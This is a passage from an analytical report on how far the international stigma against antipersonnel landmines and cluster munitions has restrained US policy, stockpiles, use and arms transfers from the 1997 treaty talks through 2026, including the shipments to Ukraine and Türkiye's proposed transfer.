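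The other exception was for mixed systems, which scatter antitank and antipersonnel mines together. The antipersonnel mines stop soldiers from reaching and disabling the antitank mines. Under the treaty, an antivehicle mine doesn't become an antipersonnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, which sets it off when someone tampers with it. The Americans wanted similar treatment for the antipersonnel mines in their mixed systems, arguing that they did the same job. But an anti-handling device is part of the mine it protects, whereas these were separate mines lying on open ground, where anyone walking past could set them off. Exempting them would have meant allowing the kind of weapon the negotiators were trying to ban.

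The conference refused both requests. Since the treaty permits no reservations, Clinton couldn't sign and then exempt Korea. His administration gave Korea as its reason for staying out, and Holbrook attributes the decision to pressure from the Pentagon.

Critics regard the Korean argument as a pretext. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that South Korean forces, not American ones, have been responsible for the mines in the demilitarized zone since October 1991. Several retired American commanders, including some who served in Korea, have said that using antipersonnel mines there has little or no military value. Officials have a better argument, which is that an American general would lead South Korean troops who use mines in a war, and the treaty's ban on assisting others could forbid this. Unlike the cluster convention, the treaty makes no concession for alliances. This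 objection explains why joining was awkward, but not why American forces needed mines outside Korea.

### What each president allowed

American policy has since reversed direction with every change of party in the White House.

| Policy | Where American forces could use antipersonnel mines | Production and supply | Joining the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1998 | Persistent mines only in Korea; other types until alternatives were ready | Exports already barred | Goal of 2006 |
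| Bush, 2004 | Persistent mines only in Korea, and nowhere after 2010; non-persistent mines anywhere | Production still permitted | Goal dropped |
| Obama, 2014 | Korea only | No production or purchase; destroy stocks not needed for Korea | Long-term aim |
| Trump, 2020 | Non-persistent mines anywhere, on a senior commander's authority | Purchase permitted | Rejected |
| Biden, 2022 | Korea only | No production, purchase or transfer; destroy stocks not needed for Korea | Long-term aim |

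President George W. Bush's officials proposed a different standard of good conduct. According to Holbrook, they argued that the danger to civilians came from persistent mines, which the United States was giving up, and from antitank mines and other leftover explosives, which the treaty did not cover. They also thought that clearing every mine wasted money that would be better spent on clearing populated places and roads. By this standard, the United States was doing well and many treaty members were not. The weak point in this argument is its reliance on self-destruct mechanisms. The Stimson Center notes that the American stock is nearly thirty years old, that its failure rates are unpredictable and often unknown, and that even a mine that works perfectly will injure whoever finds it while it is live.

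In June 2014, Barack Obama's administration announced that the United States would stop producing and buying antipersonnel mines, and that September it announced that it would limit their use to Korea. The policy followed more than two decades of work by Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, according to an earlier edition of Landmine Monitor's *United States*, which adds that Obama took no steps to join the Mine Ban Treaty.

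Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy on 31 January 2020. The White House said the restrictions could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage", and Vic Mercado, a senior Pentagon official, called mines "a vital tool in conventional warfare". Commanders could now authorise non-persistent mines anywhere in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The Pentagon said the president would no longer decide mine policy himself because Trump had concluded that it belonged with the defence secretary, like policy on every other non-nuclear weapon. The change formally treated mines as ordinary weapons, which campaigners had spent nearly thirty years persuading governments not to do.

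Under Biden, officials disagreed publicly about landmine policy. In April 2021 a Pentagon spokesperson said that Trump's policy remained in place and called mines a "vital tool". Leahy, who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected the next day. A day later Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the ambassador to the United Nations, announced that Biden intended to undo the policy (Abramson, 2021, *U.S. to Revise Landmine Policy*). The review took until June 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and was laying large numbers of mines, and American officials presented their new policy as "a sharp contrast to Russia's actions".

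The senior opposition members of four congressional committees objected that September. They asked, among other things, whether Russia, China or North Korea had taken any steps towards joining the treaty, and whether American restraint would give them a reason to. These were fair questions, since a stigma that affects only one side in a possible war puts that side at a disadvantage.

### What American forces and factories did

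American use of antipersonnel mines changed much less than American policy on them. American forces last used the mines in quantity in the 1991 Gulf War, when they laid 117,634 in Iraq and Kuwait, mostly from the air. In 2014 the State Department disclosed one later use, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. An older edition of Landmine Monitor's *United States* also mentions reports from 2009 and 2010 that American troops in Afghanistan used Claymores, which spray metal fragments in one direction and are legal under the treaty when a soldier sets them off.

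The United States last produced antipersonnel mines in 1997, when it made 450,000 artillery-delivered mines and 13,200 for the Gator air-dropped system at a total cost of $120 million. Bush's policy allowed new production for ten years, during two wars, but none took place. Trump's first administration authorized new purchases of mines but never made any. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a summary of *Landmine Monitor 2026*, does not include the United States among the five states outside the treaty that appear to be making or developing antipersonnel mines.

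The fall in the reported US stockpile is not a reliable measure of how many antipersonnel mines were destroyed. The United States reported about 10.4 million mines in 2002, and officials have given a figure of about 3 million since 2014. But a 2010 Pentagon document cited by Landmine Monitor lists about 3.3 million usable mines and another 7.2 million that were unserviceable, left over from a Korean reserve or apparently awaiting destruction. Together these roughly equal the 2002 total, so most of the apparent fall by 2010 probably came from reclassifying mines rather than destroying them. Army contractors have since dismantled mines in Texas and Oklahoma, but it is unclear how many they destroyed before the 2020 policy change.

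The remaining mines depend on batteries with a shelf life of 36 years, so the last should become unusable by the early 2030s. Obama's policy barred the Pentagon from replacing the batteries, and Biden's apparently did the same. That ban was a more serious restraint than a promise not to use mines, because a later president can withdraw a promise in a day but needs money and factories to replace three million mines.

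The Pentagon also spent more than $2 billion over two decades on alternatives to mines. It planned to give two of them, the Spider and the Scorpion, an optional mode in which the victim sets off the explosion, which would have made them antipersonnel mines. It later dropped that mode, so a soldier has to fire the weapon. The army has used the Spider in combat, and the Pentagon cancelled the Scorpion.

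For most of this period the United States also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. By about 2009 it had given over $1.2 billion for work in fifty countries, and officials cited this when defending the country's refusal to sign. In 2025 the second Trump administration froze foreign aid. Clearance programmes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe shut down as funding ran short, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). Worldwide clearance funding nonetheless held steady that year, The National reports. The freeze covered aid in general, so it is weak evidence of official attitudes to mines, but it weakened a defence that American diplomats had long used.

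### Mines for Ukraine

When the Biden administration supplied Claymores to Ukraine in 2022, officials stressed that a person had to set them off. On 20 November 2024 the administration announced that it would also send non-persistent antipersonnel mines, which the treaty bans. A second transfer followed on 2 December. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Ukraine had requested the mines and received them in November and December.

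Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said Ukraine needed the mines to slow Russian infantry, who had begun to advance on foot ahead of the armoured vehicles. According to *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024), he answered humanitarian objections by pointing to the mines' self-destruct mechanism. Biden was now relying on the argument that Trump's Pentagon had used to justify a position on mines that Biden had once called "reckless".

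The decision to send Ukraine the mines broke the administration's own policy, which barred transfers and any help with activities that the treaty prohibits. Because Ukraine belongs to the treaty, the United States was also helping a member violate it. Officials called the transfer a "limited exception" to the policy, but it is less clear how they reconciled it with Congress's export moratorium.

The war in Ukraine is the closest the American record comes to a direct test of the stigma. Ukraine wanted antipersonnel mines, the United States had them in storage, and officials could predict the reaction. The United States sent none for the first thirty-three months of Russia's invasion, then sent them once Russian tactics made them more useful. Widespread criticism of the first shipment didn't prevent a second twelve days later. If the stigma contributed to the long delay, it wasn't enough to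 prevent the transfers once the need grew. The timing may also have mattered, because Biden acted two weeks after the presidential election, when criticism at home could do him little political harm.

The way officials announced the transfer suggests that the stigma still existed. They described the mines as short-lived and the decision as exceptional, and they didn't claim that the 2022 policy had been a mistake.

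### The memo of December 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further in a memo he signed on 2 December 2025. He rescinded the Pentagon's March 2023 rules for carrying out Biden's policy and ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days, according to the text from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name. Military commanders were to identify gaps in their ability to deny ground to an enemy, and mines were among the possible remedies.

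The public learned of this only when the Washington Post obtained the memo seventeen days later. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a reprint of the Post's report, quotes Hegseth's view that mines would be a "force multiplier" in "one of the most dangerous security environments in its history". He set five objectives for the new policy, including lifting the geographic limits on use. Abramson (2026) adds in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that commanders would again decide when and where to deploy non-persistent mines. It was unclear whether Trump had continued the transfers to Ukraine.

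The 90 days ran out on 2 March 2026. No replacement policy appears to have been published by December 2026, though one may exist, since the memo itself became public only through a leak. A month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch wrote to Hegseth to ask what American policy on mines was. The old limits were therefore gone before anyone outside the government knew what, if anything, had replaced them, and the United States went to war with Iran in that interval.

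### The mines near Shiraz

In late March 2026 Iranian media published photographs of what they called explosive packages that American aircraft had dropped around Shiraz, a large city in southern Iran. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts from public images, concluded that the photographs appeared to show American antitank mines from the Gator system. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) notes that no other country in the war is known to possess Gator. A man reportedly died after picking up a mine that had landed near his car. Iranian state media reported at least one death, and other Iranian outlets reported "several".

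The Mine Ban Treaty allows even its members to use antivehicle mines, but the reported death shows that these mines can also kill a civilian who disturbs them. Campaigners have long argued that an antivehicle mine should count as an antipersonnel mine if it is so sensitive that a person can set it off by accident, but governments have never agreed on this.

Gator is one of the mixed systems that the United States tried to protect at Oslo. A full-sized dispenser holds up to 94 mines, 22 of them antipersonnel, and scatters them across an area nearly half a mile wide. A standard load would therefore have left antipersonnel mines near Shiraz, but none appears in the photographs. Amael Kotlarski, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes, said that this could be because nobody had found them. The dispensers might instead have held only antitank mines. Antipersonnel mines in Iran would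 be the first that American forces are known to have scattered since 1991.

In its letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether American forces had used Gator, with which mines, and whether they had warned civilians. The United States is outside the Mine Ban Treaty, but it has accepted Amended Protocol II, which also covers antivehicle mines and requires effective warning of air-dropped mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

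Eight months later, *Landmine Monitor 2026* still listed the United States only as "possibly" a recent user, Common Dreams reported. Human Rights Watch, which contributed to the report, omits the United States from its own list of states outside the treaty that used antipersonnel mines. The campaigners had good reason to accuse the United States if they could, so their caution suggests they lacked proof.

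### Which restraint was costly

The long period without American use is weaker evidence of the effect of stigma than it looks. After 1991 American forces mostly fought fast offensives or long campaigns against insurgents, in which they had no fixed line to defend and their own troops would have had to cross the mined ground. Holbrook thought the political consequences made future American use "highly unlikely", and he may have been right for those years. But commanders had few reasons to want mines in the wars that followed his article, and there is no well-known case of a commander who asked for them and did not get them because of how others would react.

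The Pentagon fought to keep antipersonnel mines in 1997, described them as vital in 2020 and again in 2021, and asked for greater freedom to use them in 2025. Yet when policy allowed it to buy mines, it bought none and spent its money on alternatives that needed a soldier to fire them. Officers probably valued mines enough to resist a ban, but not enough to pay for new ones and accept the argument that would follow. Stigma can influence a choice like that because the military's preference for the weapon is only moderate.

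The money for alternatives and the ban on replacing batteries are the best candidates for restraint that involved a military sacrifice. Both reduced what American forces would have available in a future war, and officials explicitly linked the search for alternatives to joining the treaty. But the army had its own reason to want the Spider, because a weapon that a soldier controls is also safer for friendly troops.

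The pressure for restraint came mostly from outside the Pentagon. Leahy worked on the issue for decades, and in June 2021 he, Representative Jim McGovern and 19 other members of Congress asked Biden to restore Obama's policy. Diplomats also had reasons to favour it, since they attended the treaty's meetings as observers and had to explain American policy to allies. In 2022 they also wanted to condemn Russian mine-laying without being criticised for America's own mine policy. Bower would expect entrapment to work under these conditions, and for a time it did. But the pressure depended on a few people and on which party held the presidency. Leahy retired in January 2023, before the transfer to Ukraine and Hegseth's memo.

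Apart from the export moratorium, American law did little to restrict antipersonnel mines. The executive branch set the limits on use, production and stockpiles, and each new administration could cancel them without a vote. The Biden administration overrode them to help an ally at war. Under Trump, the officials in charge didn't accept that mines were disgraceful, and criticism from treaty members gave them little reason to change their minds.

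## The United States and cluster munitions

Several presidents treated joining the Mine Ban Treaty as at least a distant aim, but no American administration has set out to give up cluster munitions. In November 2009 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, said that American security interests "cannot be fully ensured consistent with the terms" of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Officials promised instead to make the weapons more reliable. Yet American forces, which used cluster munitions in three wars between 1999 and 2003, have only one reported use since.

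### From Iraq to Yemen

American and British forces used almost 13,000 cluster munitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). These held an estimated 1.8 to 2 million submunitions, seven or eight times as many as the United States had dropped on Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002. In Afghanistan, one type of submunition had the same colour and size as the food packets that aircraft were dropping for civilians. Many people believe this confusion helped persuade the United States to suspend its use of cluster munitions there.

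Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) dates the last American use of cluster munitions to a strike in Yemen in 2009. Ninety-four governments had signed the convention by then, but the new stigma did not prevent the strike. In November 2024, the Congressional Research Service was still repeating officials' statement that the United States had not used cluster munitions since 2003, but its source was a press briefing from May 2008, before the Yemen strike. The Gator mines that apparently fell near Shiraz in 2026 don't count as a later use because the convention excludes mines.

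### The 1 per cent standard

While other governments were finishing the convention in spring 2008, American officials defended cluster munitions. Richard Kidd, who ran the State Department's weapons removal office, said that American forces "simply cannot fight by design or by doctrine" without at least the option of using them. He said that every American combat aircraft could carry them, and that in some cases they made up half of the artillery and rocket fire available to ground units. His claim seems hard to reconcile with the war in Iraq, where American forces were still fighting but had not used any since the invasion five years earlier. It makes more sense if he meant a future war against another large army.

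Officials also argued that a ban would cost money and might harm civilians. One cluster munition can hit many targets, so without these weapons the armed forces would need more aircraft, guns and ammunition. They suggested that most armies would instead fire heavier artillery and rocket barrages, which would destroy more infrastructure. This is a reasonable point about damage during an attack, but it leaves out the people whom duds injure afterwards.

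Stephen Mull, a senior State Department official, told reporters that the United States preferred "technological fixes" to a ban. The Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert Gates turned this preference into policy on 19 June 2008, three weeks after negotiators in Dublin had adopted the convention. After 2018, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, and nobody could waive the rule. Until then, a regional commander had to approve any use of less reliable types. The Dublin negotiators had refused to put this kind of test, based on failure rates, in the convention.

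Türkiye's offer of 47,000 M509A1 shells to Ukraine, a proposed deal described below, illustrates how much the standard would have achieved. The M509A1 is an American-designed 203 mm artillery shell that holds 180 submunitions, so the shells would contain 8,460,000 in total. The expected number of duds is that total multiplied by the failure rate. The Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent for the types in American stocks, while clearance specialists have often reported 10 to 30 per cent.

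| Failure rate | Duds from one shell | Duds from 1,000 shells | Duds from 47,000 shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (the 2008 standard) | 1.8 | 1,800 | 84,600 |
| 5 per cent (top of some makers' range) | 9 | 9,000 | 423,000 |
| 10 per cent (bottom of the clearance range) | 18 | 18,000 | 846,000 |
| 30 per cent (top of the clearance range) | 54 | 54,000 | 2,538,000 |

Cutting the failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would prevent nine in every ten duds, a large gain for farmers and clearance teams. But a cluster shell that met the standard would still leave 1.8 duds on average, more than an ordinary shell that failed every time, because the ordinary shell can leave only one. This comparison is a little unfair, since one cluster shell may do the work of several ordinary ones. But even if it replaced ten ordinary shells with a 10 per cent failure rate, those ten would leave an average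 of one dud, still fewer than the cluster shell.

The rates are also averages, and actual failure rates vary widely. Submunitions fail more often when they are old, land in mud or soft ground, or get caught in trees. A type that passes on a test range may therefore fail the standard in war, as the M85 apparently did in Lebanon. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the Pentagon could be sure of a 1 per cent rate outside the laboratory.

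### A limit on exports and a deadline that lapsed

Congress has applied the same figure to exports. Every year since 2009 it has barred the government from supplying or licensing cluster munitions unless no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions remain unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". This is stricter than a test-range standard because the weapon has to work in the places where soldiers will fire it. The recipient must also agree to use the munitions only against clearly defined military targets and never where civilians are known to be present.

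The armed forces also changed what they bought. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a cluster warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5 per cent of the submunitions failed. The Air Force acquired the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions sense individual vehicles, as one that met the 1 per cent limit. The United States halted sales of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia in 2016, and Textron, which made the CBU-105, left the cluster munitions business that year.

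The Army's older artillery stocks were the main difficulty. The Pentagon estimated in 2008 that they held more than 80 per cent of American cluster munitions. From January 2019, the 2008 rule would have barred the use of any that missed the standard, even in an emergency. On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline. Regional commanders could now use the less reliable types in extreme situations. The services would keep these weapons until they had enough better ones to replace them, but Shanahan set no date for doing so.

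Shanahan's reasons were that rivals had developed forces designed to keep American troops at a distance and that years of tight budgets had left the replacements underfunded. He and Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, also argued that a war with North Korea might require the old stocks. Shanahan kept part of the earlier policy. Any new cluster munitions the Pentagon bought would have to meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced features that reduced the danger from duds.

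For almost ten years, the 2008 policy required commanders to get approval before using a weapon they had little occasion to use. It would have significantly constrained the military only from 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled that part before it took effect. Campaigners had less leverage over cluster munitions than over mines because they could not cite an official call for the weapon's elimination. Critics could accuse the Pentagon of missing its own target for duds, but it had never promised to give up cluster munitions, which it described in both 2008 and 2017 as "legitimate weapons with clear military utility".

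### Shells and missiles for Ukraine

Ukraine asked the United States for cluster munitions in the second half of 2022, according to press reports. The Biden administration announced the first transfer on 7 July 2023. It sent 155 mm artillery shells known as dual-purpose improved conventional munitions, whose submunitions can damage armoured vehicles as well as kill people. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States had "hundreds of thousands" of the shells available. Ukraine had received some by 13 July.

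Officials defended the decision mainly by citing a shortage of ordinary shells. Ukraine was in the middle of a counteroffensive and was using them faster than the United States and its allies could replace them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the cluster shells would fill the gap until production caught up, which might take "months". Russia had already been firing cluster munitions at Ukraine since the start of the invasion, and United Nations investigators had reported Ukrainian use too.

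The supply lasted much longer than a few months. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024 and notes that the administration never disclosed the quantities. Officials also began to justify the weapons on their merits. In an April 2024 memorandum to Congress, they argued that cluster munitions were more effective than other ammunition against certain targets, required fewer shells and caused less wear on gun barrels. In September 2024, when the administration added cluster munitions for a type of air-launched glide weapon, it told Congress that they met a need in current operations. These arguments support using the weapon in any artillery war, whereas Sullivan's applied only until ordinary shells became available.

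The administration was more secretive about missiles. In September 2023 it announced a package that included cluster shells, but did not mention that it had also approved ATACMS ballistic missiles with cluster warheads. The public learned of them on 17 October, when Ukraine reportedly used them against two airfields in occupied territory and destroyed nine Russian helicopters. This secrecy is weak evidence of stigma. Officials may have been embarrassed to send more cluster munitions, but they also had a military reason to keep quiet, because Russia could have moved the helicopters if it had known about the missiles.

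Congress had written a strict standard for cluster munition exports into its spending laws, which would ordinarily have forbidden these transfers. The administration took the weapons from Pentagon stocks under an older law, the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president send military equipment abroad quickly. To get round the export moratorium, it used another part of the same act, which allows such aid if the president determines that it is "vital to the security interests of the United States" and notifies Congress.

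Allies in the convention objected mildly. Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition to the weapons. Germany said it would not supply any itself but understood the American decision. All four kept working with the United States to arm Ukraine. The choice was awkward for them because they wanted Ukraine to win and had too few ordinary shells to offer instead.

The best evidence that stigma had some effect is the delay of months between Ukraine's first requests and the July announcement. Ukraine wanted cluster shells, the United States had a huge stock of old ones, and sending them would have cost little money. Concerns about reputation and civilian harm plausibly contributed to the delay, as did the legal obstacle. But the administration was also slow to approve several other weapons for Ukraine that carried no such stigma, partly because it feared escalation. Whatever its reasons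 for waiting, it agreed to send cluster shells once ordinary shells ran short.

### The route through Germany

The American shipments also tested how far the convention restrains a member that helps a non-party. Human Rights Watch reports that Biden's 2023 transfers went through Germany, which is a member of the convention, and Poland, which is not.

Germany's position depends first on what counts as a transfer. Under the convention, a transfer involves, "in addition to the physical movement" of the weapons into or out of a country, a change in who owns and controls them. If American forces carried American shells across Germany and handed them to Ukraine somewhere else, then on that reading Germany did not transfer them, because they never belonged to Germany.

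The ban on assistance is harder for Germany to avoid. Members may not help anyone do what the convention forbids members to do, which includes giving cluster munitions to another country. Letting the shells cross German territory looks like assistance in the ordinary sense of the word. Germany's likely defence is Article 21, which allows "military cooperation and operations" with non-parties. American diplomats had worried that early drafts would disrupt NATO operations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the final text removed this problem.

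A supporter of the transit would argue that moving supplies with an ally is ordinary military cooperation, and that Article 21 does not list transit among the things members still may not do. A critic would reply that the article exists so that soldiers can fight beside an ally without becoming criminals when the ally drops a cluster bomb. Neither Germany nor the United States was fighting in Ukraine, and these shipments were meant to deliver the banned weapon. Article 21 also requires members to do their best to discourage the weapon's use, which is hard to reconcile with allowing the transit.

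The critic has the better argument about the convention's purpose, but the text is loose enough to let a government help its ally if it wants to. Australia and Britain, among other members, have accepted that a visiting ally may bring cluster munitions through their territory, while campaigners and many other members think the convention forbids it.

The convention kept Germany from sending its own cluster munitions to Ukraine, but it did not visibly obstruct American shipments, which went through. If allies' treaty duties were an important source of American restraint, we would expect to see their effect in Germany, since the United States keeps large forces there and uses it as a supply route.

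### A new purchase and an admiral's condemnation

In February 2026 reports emerged that the Pentagon had agreed to buy cluster munitions worth at least $210 million from a manufacturer owned by the Israeli government. The purchase could be consistent with Shanahan's policy, which allows the Pentagon to buy types that meet its standard. Human Rights Watch notes that the United States has continued to acquire weapons it considers reliable enough.

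The Pentagon did not buy antipersonnel mines even when policy allowed it, but it contracted to buy new cluster munitions from Israel, whose use of the weapon in Lebanon had helped to bring about the ban. Although stigma did not prevent the purchase, it may have affected the kind of weapon the Pentagon chose, because without the criticism of duds there would have been little reason to insist on a 1 per cent limit.

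On 17 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper condemned Iran's "reckless" use of cluster munitions, calling them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Campaigners have said the same for twenty years, and this description contradicts American policy. If cluster munitions are inherently indiscriminate, a lower failure rate can't make them acceptable, because the fault lies in the way they scatter bomblets over an area.

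Human Rights Watch suggested that Cooper's words could reflect a change in how the military sees the weapon. A simpler explanation is that Iran was firing cluster warheads at Israeli cities, and the campaigners' language was the most damaging available. A commander can use that language against an enemy without having thought about his own stocks. The remark is still evidence of stigma, because the accusation works only if the audience already thinks badly of the weapon. It also gave campaigners a quotation from a serving American commander, which they had lacked. They immediately used it to call on the United States to destroy its stocks and cancel new purchases, but the government's next known decision went against those demands.

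### Türkiye's request to supply Ukraine

On 3 August 2026 the State Department told Congress that Türkiye wanted to send Ukraine old American-designed weapons. Türkiye needed American permission for the transfer. Besides 12 rocket launchers, the package contained 70 ATACMS missiles with cluster warheads, 2,524 cluster rockets and the 47,000 artillery shells in the example above. The missiles, rockets and shells hold 10,151,956 submunitions in total, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. That is at least five times as many as American and British forces used in the invasion of Iraq.

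The weapons are also old. Türkiye made some of them under American licences that date from 1987, and the United States retired the shells in 1994 along with the howitzers that fired them. Human Rights Watch called the plan "dumping" and urged Congress to block it. The organisation puts the price at $256 million, while *Русия поиска обяснения от САЩ и Турция за възможна доставка*, a report by the Bulgarian public broadcaster БНТ that cites a Ukrainian military outlet, gives $283 million.

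The State Department said that it was prepared to authorise the transfer. A senior official explained that Türkiye wanted to spend its money on newer equipment and that Ukraine "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type". Ukraine had such munitions partly because Biden had sent them. His officials had first presented those transfers as a stopgap, but they were now a reason to treat a much larger shipment as routine. It is not publicly known whether the Trump administration had made the formal determination needed to bypass the export moratorium.

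Türkiye had more to explain, because its diplomats had told members of the convention in 2023, and again in September 2024, that it had not used, produced, imported or transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. It had also denied a January 2023 report that it had secretly sent cluster shells to Ukraine. After the new request became public, a source in the Turkish government told the Russian state agency RIA Novosti that Ankara knew nothing of any American plan, according to BFM.ru's *Турция предлагает обратиться к США за разъяснениями о реэкспорте оружия для Украины* (2026). This anonymous denial through Russian state media is weak evidence, and the notification to Congress named Türkiye as the country proposing the transfer.

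Ankara may never have meant the request to become public. American law requires the government to notify Congress only of transfers above a certain value, and countries sometimes divide a controversial sale into smaller parts to stay below it. Here the sellers put everything into two notifications, both above the limit. *Ukrayna’ya mühimmat satışı ‘beceriksizlik’ sonucu afişe olmuş*, a report in the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet, attributes this to incompetence. Ankara had an obvious reason for discretion because it had assured treaty members that it did not transfer cluster munitions, but its wish to keep good relations with Moscow was also a reason.

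Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, demanded explanations from both capitals and warned of serious damage to relations. She also said the weapons would cause more casualties and destruction, even though Russian forces had been firing cluster munitions at Ukraine for four years.

Congress could have stopped the transfer, but the 15-day period for objections ended on 18 August with none on record. According to the notification, the transfer would follow as soon as that period ended. Later that month, Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said that negotiations were under way. But in early September a senior source told Cumhuriyet that the sale would be drawn out because it supposedly needed a further decision from Congress. The newspaper's *Ukrayna’ya mühimmat satışına ‘Rusya’ freni* points out that the official papers contradict this, and infers that Ankara was slowing the sale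 to keep its balance with Moscow. No delivery or cancellation appears to have been reported since.

If that inference is right, Russian pressure delayed a transfer of more than ten million submunitions, and the stigma had little to do with the delay. Russia could withhold things that Türkiye wanted. Before President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan met Vladimir Putin in Bishkek, the Russian state outlet RT warned that Russia would stop accepting Türkiye as a mediator if the weapons reached Ukraine. The convention's 112 members do not appear to have threatened anything comparable.

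### Why American forces stopped using them

American use of cluster munitions fell sharply in 2003, four years before the Oslo talks began, so the convention can't have caused the initial drop. Criticism of the weapons was already growing, and the suspension in Afghanistan suggests that commanders sometimes listened to it. But American forces used almost 13,000 of them alongside the British in Iraq, so it is unlikely that shame alone made them stop a few weeks later.

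The change in the fighting explains the timing better. In his 2017 memo, Shanahan listed the targets that suit the weapon, including massed troops, targets scattered over a known area, and moving targets that gunners must hit quickly. The invasion of Iraq offered many of these. After Baghdad fell, American forces fought insurgents who lived among civilians, in towns where those forces also had to patrol, and cluster shells are poorly suited to that kind of war. Danger to American troops probably added to the reluctance during the occupation, but it had not prevented heavy use during the advance.

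Substitutes help to explain why the restraint lasted. The Army planned to buy more than 5,000 alternative rocket warheads in 2024 alone, which scatter metal fragments instead of explosive submunitions. This explanation partly overlaps with stigma, because the Army stopped buying the cluster version over its dud rate, under a Pentagon policy that responded to international criticism. Once the new warheads were in service, commanders had less need of the old ones. The campaign may therefore have reduced American use indirectly, even though officials never accepted its argument. However, Shanahan kept the old stocks because the Pentagon had too few replacements.

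The 2026 war with Iran is a harder test because Iran had large conventional forces. Ukraine had already shown that cluster missiles can destroy aircraft parked on an airfield. Human Rights Watch, writing after the war began, still gave the 2009 Yemen strike as the last American use of cluster munitions, and the Monitor did not list the United States among recent users. American commanders may have held back for the sake of reputation, particularly after Cooper had condemned Iran. They may also have had little need for cluster munitions, since they had precise missiles and bombs that could destroy parked aircraft, and no enemy army was advancing on American troops. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without records of what commanders requested and were refused.

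The war in Ukraine was the first large artillery war since 2003 in which the United States had to decide whether to use its cluster shells or supply them to others. It held back for months, then sent them to Ukraine repeatedly. Sending them may have been easier than ordering American troops to fire them. American officials still had to defend the shells in public, and they cited the kind of need that Kidd had described in 2008.

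## Other states outside the treaties

American officials publish policies, answer questions from Congress and sometimes leak memos, so observers can at least argue about their motives. Most other governments outside the treaties reveal much less. Campaigns often say that the great majority of these states follow the bans in practice, and they are right if we simply count the states that use mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) found new use by only four of the 31 states then outside the Mine Ban Treaty: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia.

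But few of the 31 fought a sustained ground war in the months the Monitor covered. Russia, Myanmar, Israel and Syria are the clearest cases, and the first two laid mines extensively. Two in four is much less reassuring than four in 31, although with so few cases a single change would alter the rate greatly.

### Users, producers and exporters

After the treaty's first years, the Monitor's lists of mine-laying governments shrank to two or three names by the late 2000s, partly because wars ended, as in Nepal. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024) names the same four states outside the treaty that the 2025 and 2026 reports do, so the count has recently been steady. The lists do not distinguish a government that lays a few hundred mines from one that lays a few hundred thousand. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled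 between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

The record on production is weaker than the record on use. More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines at some time, and as many as 40 have stopped. In the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' 2025 count, 36 of those 40 belonged to the treaty, and only Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had stopped while staying outside it. Another 12 non-parties were still listed as producers. India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines, and the other eight had declined to rule out production.

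The list of producers grew to 15 in 2026, partly because Poland had left the treaty and was preparing to produce mines. Some producers that appear inactive may still be active. Iran is one of the eight with no known production, yet Landmine Monitor reports that it recently advertised antipersonnel mines for export. The only exports by non-parties in the same findings are the American transfers to Ukraine.

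UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped making cluster munitions and that all of them except Argentina have joined the convention. Humanity & Inclusion, an aid organisation that helped found the mine campaign, cites evidence of production in 2026 for seven of the 18 other countries that still make the weapons or keep the option: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Romania, Russia and South Korea. *Cluster Munition Monitor highlights Myanmar bombing campaigns and Thai border conflict* (2026), from the Burmese news outlet DVB, instead puts the number of active manufacturers at nine and includes Myanmar.

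Israel, like Argentina, appeared for a time to have stopped producing cluster munitions. In 2020 it announced that its last known manufacturer had ceased production, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In September 2025, however, it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, which suggests that weak demand was much of the reason production had stopped. Trade between non-parties is also moving away from restraint. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's findings, describes evidence that North Korea has supplied cluster munitions to Russia, including weapons used in Ukraine in 2025.

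### How far the counts can be trusted

Nearly all these figures come from the campaigns. The Monitor's own staff and five campaign organisations review its publications. Most of the governments that fund the Monitor are parties to the treaties. The United States has also funded its research, but only on subjects such as contamination, casualties and clearance, not on whether governments obey the ban.

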